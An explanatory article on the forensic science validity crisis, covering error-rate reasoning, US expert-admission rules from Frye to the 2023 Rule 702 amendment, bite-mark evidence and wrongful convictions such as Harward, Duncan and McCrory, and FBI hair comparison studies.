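# The forensic science validity crisis as a failure of lay deference to experts

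## Expert comparison evidence and the people who must judge it

Forensic science is the use of scientific or technical methods to find, analyse and interpret evidence for legal cases. In much of this work, an examiner compares a mark or trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect and tells a court whether the two share a source. For decades, examiners told American juries that a bite mark, a hair or a bullet came from one particular source, although nobody had measured how often such statements were wrong. From the 1990s onward, DNA testing showed that juries had convicted some innocent people on this testimony. Reviewers then looked for studies supporting several of the methods and found few or none. This cast doubt on the methods themselves, not just on careless examiners, which is why the episode counts as a crisis of validity.

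### What an examiner compares

Feature comparison means judging whether a trace and a sample share a source by comparing their visible or measurable features. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, reviewed these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). The report's plainest example is a torn ransom note. Police find one half at the scene and the other in the defendant's home, and the edges fit. Jurors have all torn paper, so they can judge for themselves how unlikely it is that scraps of two different sheets would fit like that.

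Suppose an expert testifies that the third exon of a gene named DYNC1H1 is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two DNA samples. This match is almost no evidence that the samples came from the same person because, as PCAST pointed out, more than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that size. But the testimony sounds impressive, and most jurors have no way to tell whether it should impress them.

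Agreement between two samples means little until someone knows how often samples from different sources also agree. In a 1991 DNA case, federal judge John Potter wrote that without a probability, a jury cannot tell whether a shared pattern is as ordinary as a portrait having two eyes or as unique as the Mona Lisa. For DNA from a single person, laboratories follow precisely defined steps and use genetic databases to estimate the chance of a coincidental match. Bite-mark and firearms examiners have nothing comparable. They decide for themselves which features matter and how much similarity is enough, which is why PCAST classed their methods as subjective.

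### Counting errors

Experience with real cases cannot establish an error rate, because examiners are not told the correct answer afterwards. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, based on the FBI having made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knowing of only one mistake. PCAST observed that the witness had assumed every error had been discovered.

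Properly measuring examiners' accuracy requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to a test item, known to the testers independently of the examiner. For example, testers might fire two bullets from one gun and a third from another, without telling the examiner which is which. They can then calculate two rates. The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different sources that examiners wrongly declare a match. Sensitivity is the share of comparisons from the same source that they correctly declare a match. Neither rate is useful alone, because an examiner who called everything a match would have perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 100 percent.

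Jurors want yet another number, the probability that the samples share a source given that the examiner has declared a match. That depends partly on how likely a shared source was before the comparison. PCAST gave the formula in an appendix. The probability is BF / (BF + POR), where BF, the Bayes factor, is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and POR is the prior odds against a shared source.

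With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, BF is 18. If the other evidence makes a shared source as likely as not, POR is 1 and the match raises the probability of a shared source to about 95 percent. If the suspect is one of ten equally plausible people, POR is 9 and the probability is two in three. If police found the suspect by searching a database of 100,000 people, some statisticians would set POR at 100,000, and the probability falls to roughly one in 5,600. The examiner could say the same thing to the jury in all three cases. PCAST conceded that the formula is awkward in court, since people disagree about the prior odds and many jurors may not follow the calculation. Some commentators would therefore give jurors only the measured rates and let them do their own reasoning.

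The measured error rates are also uncertain. By the usual 95 percent standard, a study with no errors in 100 independent tests is still compatible with a true error rate of 3 percent, and one with no errors in ten tests is compatible with 26 percent. The rates also depend on how one counts "inconclusive" answers, which mean that the evidence supports neither a match nor an exclusion. PCAST imagined a method that produced, in 1,000 tests, 990 inconclusives, ten false matches and no correct answers. Its false positive rate is 1 percent of all tests, but 100 percent of the tests in which the examiner reached a conclusion. PCAST wanted juries to hear the 100 percent figure, because evidence against a defendant usually comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion.

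When a method depends on the examiner's judgement, nobody can inspect its steps one by one. Researchers can still test it with a black-box study, in which they give many examiners items with known answers and count the errors, without looking at how the examiners reason. The FBI ran one such study with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of fingerprints.

A black-box study tests a method, while a proficiency test, given repeatedly, checks whether a particular examiner gets the right answers. In a blind proficiency test, the examiner does not know it is a test. People tend to perform differently when they know they are being tested, which is why the Transportation Security Administration hides weapons in luggage and sends it unannounced through its own checkpoints. Forensic laboratories disagree about whether all of them could run similar tests. An easy test also proves little, and the president of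 the leading American proficiency-testing firm told a 2015 meeting that "Easy tests are favored by the community," according to PCAST.

### Judge, jury and lawyers

In an American criminal trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Lawyers call this decision admission, and they call the judge's duty to keep out unreliable expert testimony gatekeeping. The jurors decide how far to believe the testimony they hear, which lawyers call its weight. The prosecution and defence can influence both decisions by objecting to the other side's expert, cross-examining that expert before the jury, and calling their own. The judge may also appoint an independent expert, and may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

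*Rule 702* (2023), printed in the U.S. Code with its drafters' notes, requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the conditions for admission. The drafters wrote that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge who admits an expert has not found that the expert is right. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the jury must recognise when admitted testimony is too weak to support a conviction. The judge need not make any finding of reliability unless somebody objects, so a method may go unchecked if the defence lawyer does not see its weakness.

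### The admission rules from Frye to Rule 702

The oldest standard comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) traces the case to a murder, a retracted confession and the psychologist William Moulton Marston's lie-detection test, which relied on systolic blood pressure. The judges refused to admit the test. They held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

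A judge can apply *Frye* without knowing any science, by finding out what the specialists think and following them. The hard part is deciding who the specialists are. If the field of bite-mark comparison consists of bite-mark examiners, general acceptance is almost automatic, since few people spend a career on a technique they reject. PCAST noted that the *Frye* judges had not consulted lie-detector experts, and argued that the relevant community for feature comparison includes statisticians and other measurement scientists.

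Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 702, in its original form, let a qualified expert testify whenever specialised knowledge would help the jury. It contained no mention of general acceptance, and lawyers argued for years about whether *Frye* had survived. The answer came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil suit against a drug company. *Frye* no longer governed the federal courts. A trial judge now had to make a preliminary assessment of whether the expert's reasoning or methodology was scientifically valid and applied properly to the facts. The justices listed things to consider:

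- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how practitioners carry it out
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

*Daubert* is much harder than *Frye* for a judge without scientific training to apply. Under *Frye* a judge could rely on the specialists' verdict, but under *Daubert* the judge has to look at the studies and decide whether they show anything. The justices set no maximum error rate and made no single factor on the *Daubert* list decisive, so a judge may admit a method whose error rate nobody knows.

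*Daubert* dealt with science, but many forensic examiners rested their conclusions on training and experience. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges' gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony, scientific or not. The case followed a tyre blowout that overturned a vehicle and killed a passenger. The survivors' expert inspected the tyre and blamed a defect because he saw too little sign of any other cause. The Court held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in excluding this witness. It said that an expert who relies on experience must show the same intellectual rigour in court as experts in the field do in their ordinary work.

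That standard both helps and hinders a judge facing a feature-comparison expert. An examiner can no longer escape scrutiny by saying that the work is not science. But if nobody in the field measures errors, an examiner who has never measured them is as rigorous as the rest of the field. The justices saw some of this danger and remarked that general acceptance does not help where the discipline itself lacks reliability, as with astrology.

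An amendment in 2000 wrote the substance of these rulings into Rule 702. Besides being qualified and helpful, an expert now had to rely on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The drafters still allowed testimony based on experience, and cited with approval a case in which a court admitted the testimony of a handwriting examiner with years of practice. They added that such a witness must explain how the experience leads to the conclusion, and that a judge must do more than take the expert's word.

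The latest change to Rule 702 took effect on 1 December 2023, and its history shows how much the rule still leaves open. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the reporter of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules recounts that Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, telephoned him in 2016. Lander wanted an official note with standards for forensic testimony. When he learned that notes can only accompany an amendment, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma". The reporter later drafted a separate Rule 707, which would have required prosecutors to produce empirical studies of a forensic method's accuracy and evidence of the examiner's own proficiency. The committee rejected the draft because it seemed to overlap with Rule 702, members had no settled definition of "forensic", and they disliked singling out one kind of expert.

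The amendment that passed was narrower. The rule now explicitly requires the side offering the expert to show the judge that each condition is more likely than not satisfied. This was added because many courts had been leaving the expert's factual basis and application of the method to the jury as questions of weight. The final condition now requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method, so a judge can exclude a conclusion that goes further than the method allows. In the accompanying note, the committee advised forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty where a method is subjective. It also advised that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible", but a judge can still admit a comparison without one.

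All of this binds only the federal courts. By 2016, more than half the states had rules that followed the federal ones in key respects, while others kept *Frye* or a version of it.

### The lay evaluator's problem

The drafters of the original Rule 702 adopted a common-sense test for when to call an expert, which was whether an untrained layman could decide the issue intelligently without one. Jurors should therefore hear experts only on questions they cannot settle themselves. This makes them lay evaluators, people who must decide whether to believe an expert without being able to check the expert's reasoning. Most judges are in the same position when the subject is toolmarks or hair. Lay evaluators can still rely on deference, which means accepting a claim because an expert makes it rather than because one has assessed the grounds for it. To decide whom to defer to, they can look to indirect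 cues, signs of expertise that are visible without any grasp of the subject, such as credentials, confidence, agreement among experts or a record of success. Philosophers have long asked whether these cues can justify belief. A measured error rate is more useful than most such cues, since a juror can understand "wrong one time in twenty" while knowing nothing about toolmarks. But jurors can use an error rate only if someone has measured it and someone in the courtroom brings it up.

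### The crisis in outline

PCAST supplies most of the dates up to 2016.

- **1989:** A New York court rejected DNA evidence because of weak laboratory procedures. Scientists then rebuilt the method, and in the following decade it began to expose wrongful convictions. By 2016 it had exonerated 342 people.
- **2002:** The FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope. In 11 percent of the matches the hairs came from different people.
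- **2004:** A National Research Council committee found too little data to support tying one bullet to another through the composition of the lead.
- **2005:** An international committee found that confirmation bias had contributed to the FBI's fingerprint misidentification after the Madrid train bombing.
- **2009:** The National Research Council reported that much forensic evidence reached trial without meaningful validation.
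- **2015:** The Justice Department and the FBI released early results of a review of hair testimony. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95 percent of the cases in which their testimony helped to incriminate a defendant at trial.
- **2016:** PCAST found that several feature-comparison methods, bite marks above all, still lacked adequate testing.
- **2023:** The amended Rule 702 took effect.
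- **2026:** Courts were still overturning convictions that rested on these methods.

People who accept most of this chronology still disagree about what went wrong. Scientific reviewers say that only tests with known answers can establish that a method works, and that examiners testified without them. Many practitioners and prosecutors reply that trained judgement is reliable and that the reviewers misjudged it. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) objected to PCAST's logic and accused its members of bias. Others blame the way jurors and judges decided whom to believe, because they relied on credentials and confidence when neither was a good guide to accuracy. Critics of the courts answer that judges could have excluded untested methods but seldom did, and that cross-examination failed to expose the lack of testing.

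## Bite-mark evidence in court from 1975 to 2026

Bite-mark comparison fared worst in PCAST's review, but by then American courts had been admitting it for four decades. One reason judges gave was that it seemed easy to check. A dentist could put a photograph of a wound next to a cast of the defendant's teeth, and anyone in the courtroom could compare the two.

### From the wound to the opinion

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a draft review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarised the steps that the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) recommends for examining a suspected bite mark. The ABFO certifies dentists in forensic odontology, which is dentistry applied to legal cases. The examiner first decides whether the injury is a human bite. The examiner photographs the mark, looks for the two curves left by the upper and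 lower teeth, and checks whether their size and shape fit a human jaw. If they do, the examiner swabs the injury for biological traces and takes an impression of it.

The examiner also needs a cast of the suspect's teeth. Traditionally, the examiner traces the biting edges of the front teeth onto a transparent sheet and lays it over the wound or a cast of the wound. Software can now produce the overlay from a scan. Some examiners press the cast of the teeth into wax or skin to make a test bite. The ABFO also advises comparing the wound with the teeth of people who are not suspects.

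The ABFO's 2018 guidelines allow an examiner only to exclude the suspect, not exclude the suspect, or call the comparison inconclusive. They do not endorse the word "match", although examiners had told juries about matches for decades.

Examiners decide for themselves how much similarity is enough and what to do when a tooth does not fit. They can attribute the difference to stretched skin, and some have enlarged or shrunk the photograph to compensate. Mary Bush of the University at Buffalo and her colleagues tested this in 2010 and found that skin distorts unevenly even within one bite, so no single rescaling can correct it. An examiner who rescales the photograph may explain away a difference that should have cleared an innocent person.

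A bite-mark identification is valid only if people's front teeth differ enough to single out one biter, skin records those differences accurately, and the examiner can interpret the mark. The dispute does not extend to identifying dead bodies from dental records, which is much easier because dentists can compare the full set of teeth with X-rays taken in life.

### People v. Marx and the argument from looking

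In *People v. Marx* (1975), the California Court of Appeal upheld Walter Marx's conviction for killing a woman who had a bite wound on her nose. Three dentists had testified that his teeth made the wound. The judges acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites. California courts applied the *Frye* test at the time, and on a strict reading of it, the dentists should not have been allowed to testify.

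The judges got around this by reading *Frye* as a guard against techniques that a judge or jury would have to accept on faith, such as the lie detector, where only the operator can interpret the graph. The dentists in *Marx* had shown their models, photographs, X-rays and slides, so whoever decided the facts could look at these and use common sense. The wound was also unusually deep and distinct, unlike some in later cases.

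The judges had noticed the danger of deference and believed they had avoided it, since nobody had to take the dentists' word for the resemblance. The same reasoning works for PCAST's example of a torn ransom note because jurors have experience of torn paper, but they have no comparable experience of tooth marks in skin.

Judge Potter's objection to matches without probabilities, from the 1991 DNA case *United States v. Yee*, also applies to bite marks. A juror can see in a photograph that a gap in a bruise lines up with a gap in a cast, but not how many other people's teeth would line up equally well or how far the skin moved during the bite. The juror is still taking the dentist's word on both, and may not realise it.

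Other courts admitted bite-mark comparison after *Marx*, often by citing one another. Bowers wrote in an undated critique of the method that it remained admissible as opinion evidence in every American state.

### Are front teeth unique?

Warnings about bite-mark identification appeared in print before *Marx*. In 1960 Ron Fearnhead of the London Hospital Medical College had people bite into foods such as cheese, apples and chocolate, then tried to match the bites to models of their teeth. He matched them correctly, but he also found a model from outside the experiment that fitted the marks just as well as the teeth that had made them. Fearnhead concluded that courts should never admit identifications from bruises in flesh, and should be extremely critical of those from bites in food. One coincidence cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a good fit can be a false match, even in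 food.

In 1984, Raymond Rawson and colleagues claimed that human teeth were unique "beyond any reasonable doubt". They measured 12 features in each of 397 wax bites and calculated that the chance of two people's teeth matching on all 12 was less than one in six trillion. They also claimed that a match on five teeth was enough to be confident that nobody else could have made a mark.

The enormous number comes from multiplying the possible positions of each tooth. Six teeth that could each sit in about 135 distinguishable positions would give roughly six trillion combinations. This calculation is valid only if each tooth's position is independent of the others, but a crowded tooth pushes its neighbours. Rawson's team assumed independence without evidence and, as PCAST noted, never compared the 397 bites with each other to see whether any matched.

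In 2011, Bush and her colleagues compared laser scans of 344 dental casts. Under Rawson's model, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match in the collection was below one in a million, but they found 32. The casts make 58,996 possible pairs, so if each match was a pair, about one pair in 1,800 agreed on five teeth. That is still fairly rare, so front teeth do carry some information. But at that rate, a city of 100,000 adults would have more than 50 people whose teeth matched any given set.

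Other research on whether each person's teeth are unique has been limited. One much-cited study supporting uniqueness compared five pairs of identical twins. In 2015, reviewers searched more than 1,200 articles and found four studies that claimed uniqueness and nine that had found matches between different people's teeth. They concluded that nobody had proved the claim. By 2019, forensic dentists, statisticians and lawyers at a NIST-funded workshop thought the question was no longer relevant, because they considered it highly unlikely that any set of features could define one person's teeth.

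### What skin does to a bite

A laser scan of a plaster cast is also far cleaner than the bite marks examiners see in criminal cases. Skin stretches by an amount that depends on where the bite lands and how the body is positioned and moving.

In 2015, Lewis and Marroquin measured how much skin distorts a bite mark. They pressed a dental stamp onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions, and photographed the marks. The width of individual teeth was off by as much as 53.8 percent and the width of the arch by up to 41.9 percent. The distortion was uneven across the arch, so an examiner could not have corrected for it by measuring one part. In work on cadavers, Bush and her colleagues made repeated bites with a single set of teeth and found that no two marks looked the same.

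A distorted bite mark can appear to match the wrong person's teeth. In another cadaver study, the researchers could not exclude upwards of 16 percent of the sets of teeth that had not made the bite. Sauerwein and colleagues expected worse results in real cases, because cadaver skin has lost some elasticity and does not bruise, swell or heal, and cadavers do not struggle. This is hard to test directly because people would have to bite other people hard during realistic struggles. Participants at the 2019 workshop conceded that an ethics board might never approve such an experiment.

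### How often examiners get it wrong

Examiners do not agree even on which injuries are bites. Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty showed 38 ABFO-certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries and asked whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct arches and tooth marks. All 38 agreed on the first question in only four cases, and at least 90 percent agreed on all three questions in only eight.

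This was a test of agreement, not accuracy, and examiners who all agreed could all be wrong. But when they disagree about whether an injury is a bite, some of them must be wrong. In an Australian study from 2013, 15 forensic dentists looked at six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed as bites. The dentists with more than 20 years' experience tended to disagree the most, which makes the problem worse for a jury because long experience is one of the first indirect cues a juror would use. In a British study from 2016, some forensic dentists changed their minds when they looked at the same injuries again after eight weeks.

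The earliest experiment on identifying a biter appeared in the same year as *Marx*. David Whittaker had 24 volunteers bite fresh pigskin and asked two examiners to match photographs of the bites to models of the volunteers' teeth. They misattributed 28 percent of the photographs taken immediately, 65 percent of those taken after an hour and 84 percent of those taken after a day. Random guessing would be wrong about 96 percent of the time, so the examiners did get some information from the marks, but not much after a day. Police often find a victim hours after an attack.

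In a later workshop study, published in 2001, 32 ABFO-certified examiners compared four bite marks with seven sets of teeth. In 11 percent of the comparisons with the wrong teeth, they reported at least a possible match. Two weaknesses in the study could have made the examiners look more accurate than they were. The right teeth were always among the seven, so an examiner could do well by picking the closest fit, which would not work in a case where the police have the wrong man. Also, three of the four bites came from criminal cases, and the study counted the convicted defendant as the true biter, so a wrongful conviction would have made the answer key wrong.

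Two other studies had firmer ground truth because the researchers made the bites themselves:

- In a second 2001 study, ten certified examiners each took ten tests with pigskin bites and two possible biters. The right teeth were missing from only two of the tests. The false positive rate averaged 15.9 percent.
- In 2010, Avon and colleagues used a biting machine on live pigs. They showed the examiners the teeth of three people, but one of those three had made none of the bites, and a fourth person, whose teeth the examiners never saw, had made some of them. For that fourth person's bites, the nine certified examiners in the study wrongly declared a match 17 percent of the time.

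Both results are close to one in six. The samples are small and pigs differ from people, so the true rate in casework could be well above or below this. Most of the other simplifications in the 2001 study made the task easier for the examiners, because the researchers used fresh bites, kept those with enough detail, and usually included the right answer.

Under the formula in PCAST's appendix, a false-positive rate of one in six would give a declared match a Bayes factor of only 6, even if examiners never missed a true match. Such a match would raise the probability that a suspect was the biter from 50 percent to about 86 percent, or from 10 percent to 40 percent if the suspect was one of ten equally plausible ones. Neither result is close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though the 86 percent could matter in a case with other strong evidence.

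PCAST concluded that bite-mark comparison was far from foundationally valid and advised against spending much money to rescue it. Some practitioners had objected that excluding it from court would make some convictions harder. PCAST replied that the remedy was to develop a valid method. It later invited the Justice Department and others to submit any studies it had overlooked on the methods it had faulted, and reported that the department had none to add.

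NIST's reviewers examined about 400 publications and found that the data supported none of the three premises. The findings also undercut the ABFO's retreat from "match" to "not exclude". According to NIST, "not exclude" means that a person's teeth could have caused the mark. The reviewers found no adequate support for an examiner's ability to reach even that conclusion, or to exclude someone. They made what NIST described as "minor updates" after public comment for the final version, *Bitemark Analysis* (2023).

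Soon afterwards, the body that coordinates American forensic standards changed the remit of its dentistry subcommittee, which no longer develops standards for recognising, comparing or identifying bite marks (*Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?*, 2023). The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2016) had already recommended that courts exclude bite-mark comparison until researchers had established and tested criteria for it, noting that no accrediting body recognised in the state offered accreditation in the method. These changes did not release people whom juries had already convicted.

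### Keith Harward

In September 1982 a man in a sailor's uniform broke into a home in Newport News, Virginia. He beat Jesse Perron to death, then raped Perron's wife and bit her legs. Investigators had dentists examine the teeth of the crew of the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, which was in the shipyard nearby. The following year, investigators came to suspect Keith Harward, one of the sailors aboard, after a girlfriend accused him of biting her in a quarrel.

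Perron's wife did not identify Harward. At trial, two forensic dentists, Lowell Levine and Alvin Kagey, told the jury that Harward's teeth had made the bite marks and almost ruled out anyone else. A jury convicted him in 1983, and a second jury convicted him again in 1986 after an appeal court overturned the first verdict on a legal point.

The dentists' qualifications, confidence and agreement with each other gave those jurors indirect cues that seemed to support the testimony. But dentists who share an untested method can share its mistakes, and a method with many false positives is poorly suited to screening a ship's crew. If dentists wrongly declared a match one time in six, comparing the marks with the teeth of 1,000 innocent sailors would produce about 167 false matches.

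DNA testing eventually excluded Harward and matched Jerry Crotty, another sailor on the *Carl Vinson*, who had since died in an Ohio prison. The Virginia Supreme Court declared Harward innocent in April 2016, after he had spent 33 years in prison.

### Jimmie Duncan

Jimmie "Chris" Duncan was babysitting his girlfriend's toddler, Haley Oliveaux, in West Monroe, Louisiana, in December 1993. He told police he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and came back to find her face down in the water. Police first booked him for negligent homicide. Then the pathologist Steven Hayne and the forensic dentist Michael West examined the body and reported bite marks and signs of sexual assault, and prosecutors raised the charge to first-degree murder.

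The jury at Duncan's 1998 trial heard that the marks matched his teeth. It also heard from a jailhouse informant who claimed that Duncan had confessed. The jurors convicted Duncan and sentenced him to death without seeing the video of West's examination. ProPublica, which investigated the evidence with Verite News in 2025, reported that the video shows West grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into and across the child's body, seemingly creating marks where there had been none. West has said that he was using a "direct comparison" technique, which involves pressing a mould onto the suspected bite.

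The *Marx* argument fails here in a way that *Yee* does not cover. If West's mould made the marks, they would naturally resemble Duncan's teeth. A juror who carefully compared the photographs with the cast, using the common sense the California judges wanted, would then only have become more confident in the wrong conclusion. The jurors needed to see how the marks were made.

Duncan's new lawyers found a medical expert who considered the death an accidental drowning, and the informant took back his story. A Louisiana judge overturned the conviction in April 2025, and Duncan left prison on bail that December while prosecutors appealed. In June 2026 all seven justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision. Justice Cade Cole noted that the supposed bite marks had been the only physical evidence tying Duncan to the alleged crime. Drawing on a defence expert's testimony, he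 wrote that attributing them to Duncan was scientifically indefensible and that a human bite could not have produced the angles shown in the video. Chief Justice John Weimer compared the evidence to the water tests once used on suspected witches.

Duncan is free, and nine other prisoners had already won release after convictions that rested partly on inaccurate evidence from West and Hayne. The local district attorney, Steve Tew, still maintains that Duncan is guilty. He argued that the state did not need the bite marks because Duncan was alone with the child, but that fact does not show that there was a murder. Tew told the court in April that he would retry Duncan if the state lost the appeal, but he did not name a charge. The child's mother supported Duncan's release.

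### Charles McCrory

Someone beat and stabbed Julie McCrory to death at her home in Andalusia, Alabama, in May 1985. The medical examiner noticed two small indentations on the back of her right arm, together no wider than a penny, and decided they were a bite. Police suspected her husband Charles, who had recently moved out and had had an affair.

The prosecution's expert was Richard Souviron, a dentist famous for testifying against the serial killer Ted Bundy in 1979. He was cautious at first. HR NEWS's *A Judge Called the Bite-Mark Evidence 'Rank Speculation.'* (2026) quotes a letter he wrote in August, two months before the trial, which said that only one of the 28 photographs was usable for a direct comparison. Souviron wrote that McCrory's teeth could have made the marks, but that barring unusual circumstances, nobody could make a positive identification from two teeth. He thought relying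 on them alone would not be in the interest of justice.

The expert made the identification at trial anyway. McCrory's lawyer, Larry Grissett, had his own dentist sit through the testimony. Grissett told Segura and Smith (2026), in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*, that the dentist thought the expert could not possibly say what he was saying. The jurors also heard about the affair and that McCrory's car had been seen near the house before dawn. But police had found no murder weapon and no blood connecting McCrory to the scene. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to life in prison.

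Souviron withdrew his testimony in a 2019 affidavit. According to the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet's *Belirsiz bir iz yüzünden müebbet yedi!*, he said he had worked only from photographs, no longer believed his comparison was reliable, and was not certain that teeth had made the marks. Supreme Court Case Tracker's *McCrory v. Alabama* reports that other forensic experts testified at a hearing that the injury was not a human bite. Prosecutors offered McCrory release from prison if he admitted the killing, but he refused.

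After the expert disavowed the bite-mark testimony against McCrory, the state defended the conviction with the reasoning in *Marx*. The Alabama attorney general's office argued in 2021 that jurors could have matched the photographs to the mould of McCrory's teeth without any expert, and the state appeals court accepted this. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2024.

On 21 September 2026 the federal judge Austin Huffaker vacated McCrory's conviction. He called identification by bite mark "grossly unreliable" and "nothing more than rank speculation". He said the idea that the jurors could have made the match themselves "blinks reality". He reasoned that if an expert could not testify to a comparison because it was junk science, a jury should not have considered it either. Huffaker also found the rest of the evidence thin, and held that the bite-mark testimony had made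 the trial fundamentally unfair. He did not declare McCrory innocent, which was not the question before him.

Alabama must begin a new trial or release McCrory within 180 days after the order becomes final. In October the attorney general's office asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory's lawyers asked the court to release him on bond. Segura and Smith reported on 28 October that he was still in prison, and two days later HR NEWS reported no known ruling on either request.

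## Hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis at the FBI laboratory

Individual dentists gave bite-mark testimony, but much of the hair testimony American juries heard came from the FBI laboratory, whose name was an indirect cue that no private dentist could offer. Few jurors have ever looked at two hairs under a microscope, so the California judges' argument in *Marx* that anyone could look and decide was little help here. The laboratory also matched bullets by the chemistry of their lead. In both methods, examiners observed similarities and then told juries more about what those similarities meant than anyone knew.

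### How examiners compare hairs

Investigators have examined hairs under microscopes since the 19th century, but the practice became common in American cases only in the 1970s. The Department of Justice described the steps in a 2016 paper defending the method. The examiner first checks that the hair is human, works out which part of the body it came from, and decides whether it has enough visible features to be worth comparing. The examiner then views it side by side with hairs from the suspect under a comparison microscope. The examiner can compare more than 20 features, including the scales on the surface, the pigment granules and air pockets in the main body of the hair, and the core.

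Hairs from one head differ, so the Department's laboratories ask for about 25 from each person. The suspect remains a possible source if every feature of the crime-scene hair falls within the range of that sample. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that an examiner may find one feature in one of the suspect's hairs and another in a second, and declare the sample consistent even though no single hair in it looks like the one from the crime scene. People with more varied hair are therefore easier to include by mistake.

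A jury learns little from hearing that two hairs are "indistinguishable," because nobody knows how many other people's hairs would look the same. *Hair analysis is a flawed forensic technique, study says* (2016) notes that no database records how common each feature is. The Department of Justice conceded that the number of people who could be the source of a given hair is unknown. Cole and colleagues remarked that an examiner would use the same word whether that number was ten or ten million.

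Specialists understood the limits of hair comparison early on. By 1976, Barry Gaudette, a prominent researcher in the field, held that an examiner should say only that a person could be the source of a hair. By 1985, senior FBI staff had accepted that hair could not identify one individual. Yet two former heads of the FBI's hair unit later told the *Washington Post* that nobody had properly trained them to say how often hairs from different people appear to match, which is an obvious question for a juror to ask.

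### The studies behind the method

The Department's main evidence was a set of studies that Gaudette published in the 1970s. In the 1974 study, a single examiner scored 861 head hairs from 100 people on 23 categories of features. When the scores of two hairs from different people showed fewer than four differences, the examiner compared the hairs under a microscope. The Department reported 370,230 comparisons and nine pairs that the examiner could not tell apart. Taken at face value, that is a false positive rate of less than one in 40,000.

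PCAST reviewed these studies and repeated an objection that other scientists had made decades earlier. The examiner knew that every pair of hairs came from two different people, so they had a reason to keep looking until they found a difference. The examiner also never compared hairs from the same head, so the study could not measure sensitivity, and a low false positive rate means little without that measurement.

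In 1990 two scientists at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police laboratory repeated the exercise, with two examiners each looking at all the pairs. The examiners matched no hairs from different people, but they also consistently matched almost none from the same person. The scientists thought the examiners should have matched 15 of the same-person pairs, but both examiners matched only two of them. Each examiner also classified features differently from one day to the next. Such inconsistency adds spurious differences between hairs, which makes false matches rarer but also hides true ones.

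Gaudette's 1978 study was closer to real casework. He gave each of three trainees with a year of training one hair to compare with 100 reference hairs. The trainees did not know that the 100 hairs came from 100 different people, one of whom was the source. Two trainees picked the right hair and no other. The third declared four matches, three of them wrong, so half of the six declared matches were false.

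The Department's paper reported only one error by the third trainee. PCAST traced the discrepancy to a passage in Gaudette's article. After talking to other examiners, the trainee had dropped one of his wrong choices. Gaudette then examined the other two and ruled out one, but could not distinguish the second from the trainee's hair. Another experienced examiner also ruled out one of the two, but chose the one Gaudette had kept. If these revisions count as corrections, the trainee did fairly well, but two experienced examiners reached opposite conclusions about both hairs.

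The remaining human-hair studies in the Department's paper were even weaker. In 1983, one researcher worked through seven blind problems set by a neutral party and reported her "100 percent accuracy" in a single sentence. In 1984, two examiners compared hairs from twins and triplets, and PCAST put their false positive rate at one in 12. PCAST concluded that none of this gave a scientific basis for calling the method valid and reliable.

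### The FBI's DNA check

The best evidence came from the FBI itself. In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, Houck and Budowle (2002) reviewed hairs that the FBI laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. Mitochondrial DNA can be recovered from hairs without roots, which ordinary DNA tests usually cannot analyze. In 170 examinations, microscopic comparison had produced 80 associations between a questioned hair and a known person. Mitochondrial DNA testing excluded nine of the 80, or 11 percent.

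The true figure could be higher. Relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, and unrelated people sometimes do too, so a mitochondrial match does not prove that the other 71 associations were right.

This 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share of hairs from other people that examiners wrongly declared matches. Houck and Budowle could not calculate that rate because they did not know how many hairs from other people the examiners had correctly excluded. Laboratories often do not run DNA tests on hairs that examiners have already excluded under the microscope. If examiners had correctly excluded 91 hairs, the false positive rate would be 9 in 100, or 9 percent. If they had correctly excluded 891, it would be 1 percent, though 11 percent of the declared matches would be wrong in both cases.

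The false positive rate can be much lower than the share of matches that are false. Gaudette's trainees made three false matches in almost 300 comparisons between hairs from different people, a false positive rate of about 1 percent. But half their matches were false, because each trainee had 99 chances to pick a wrong hair and only one chance to pick the right one.

The 11 percent figure is closer than the other to what a juror needs to know, as PCAST pointed out. But it is an average over the cases that reached the FBI, and it depends on how often the police had sent in hair from the right person.

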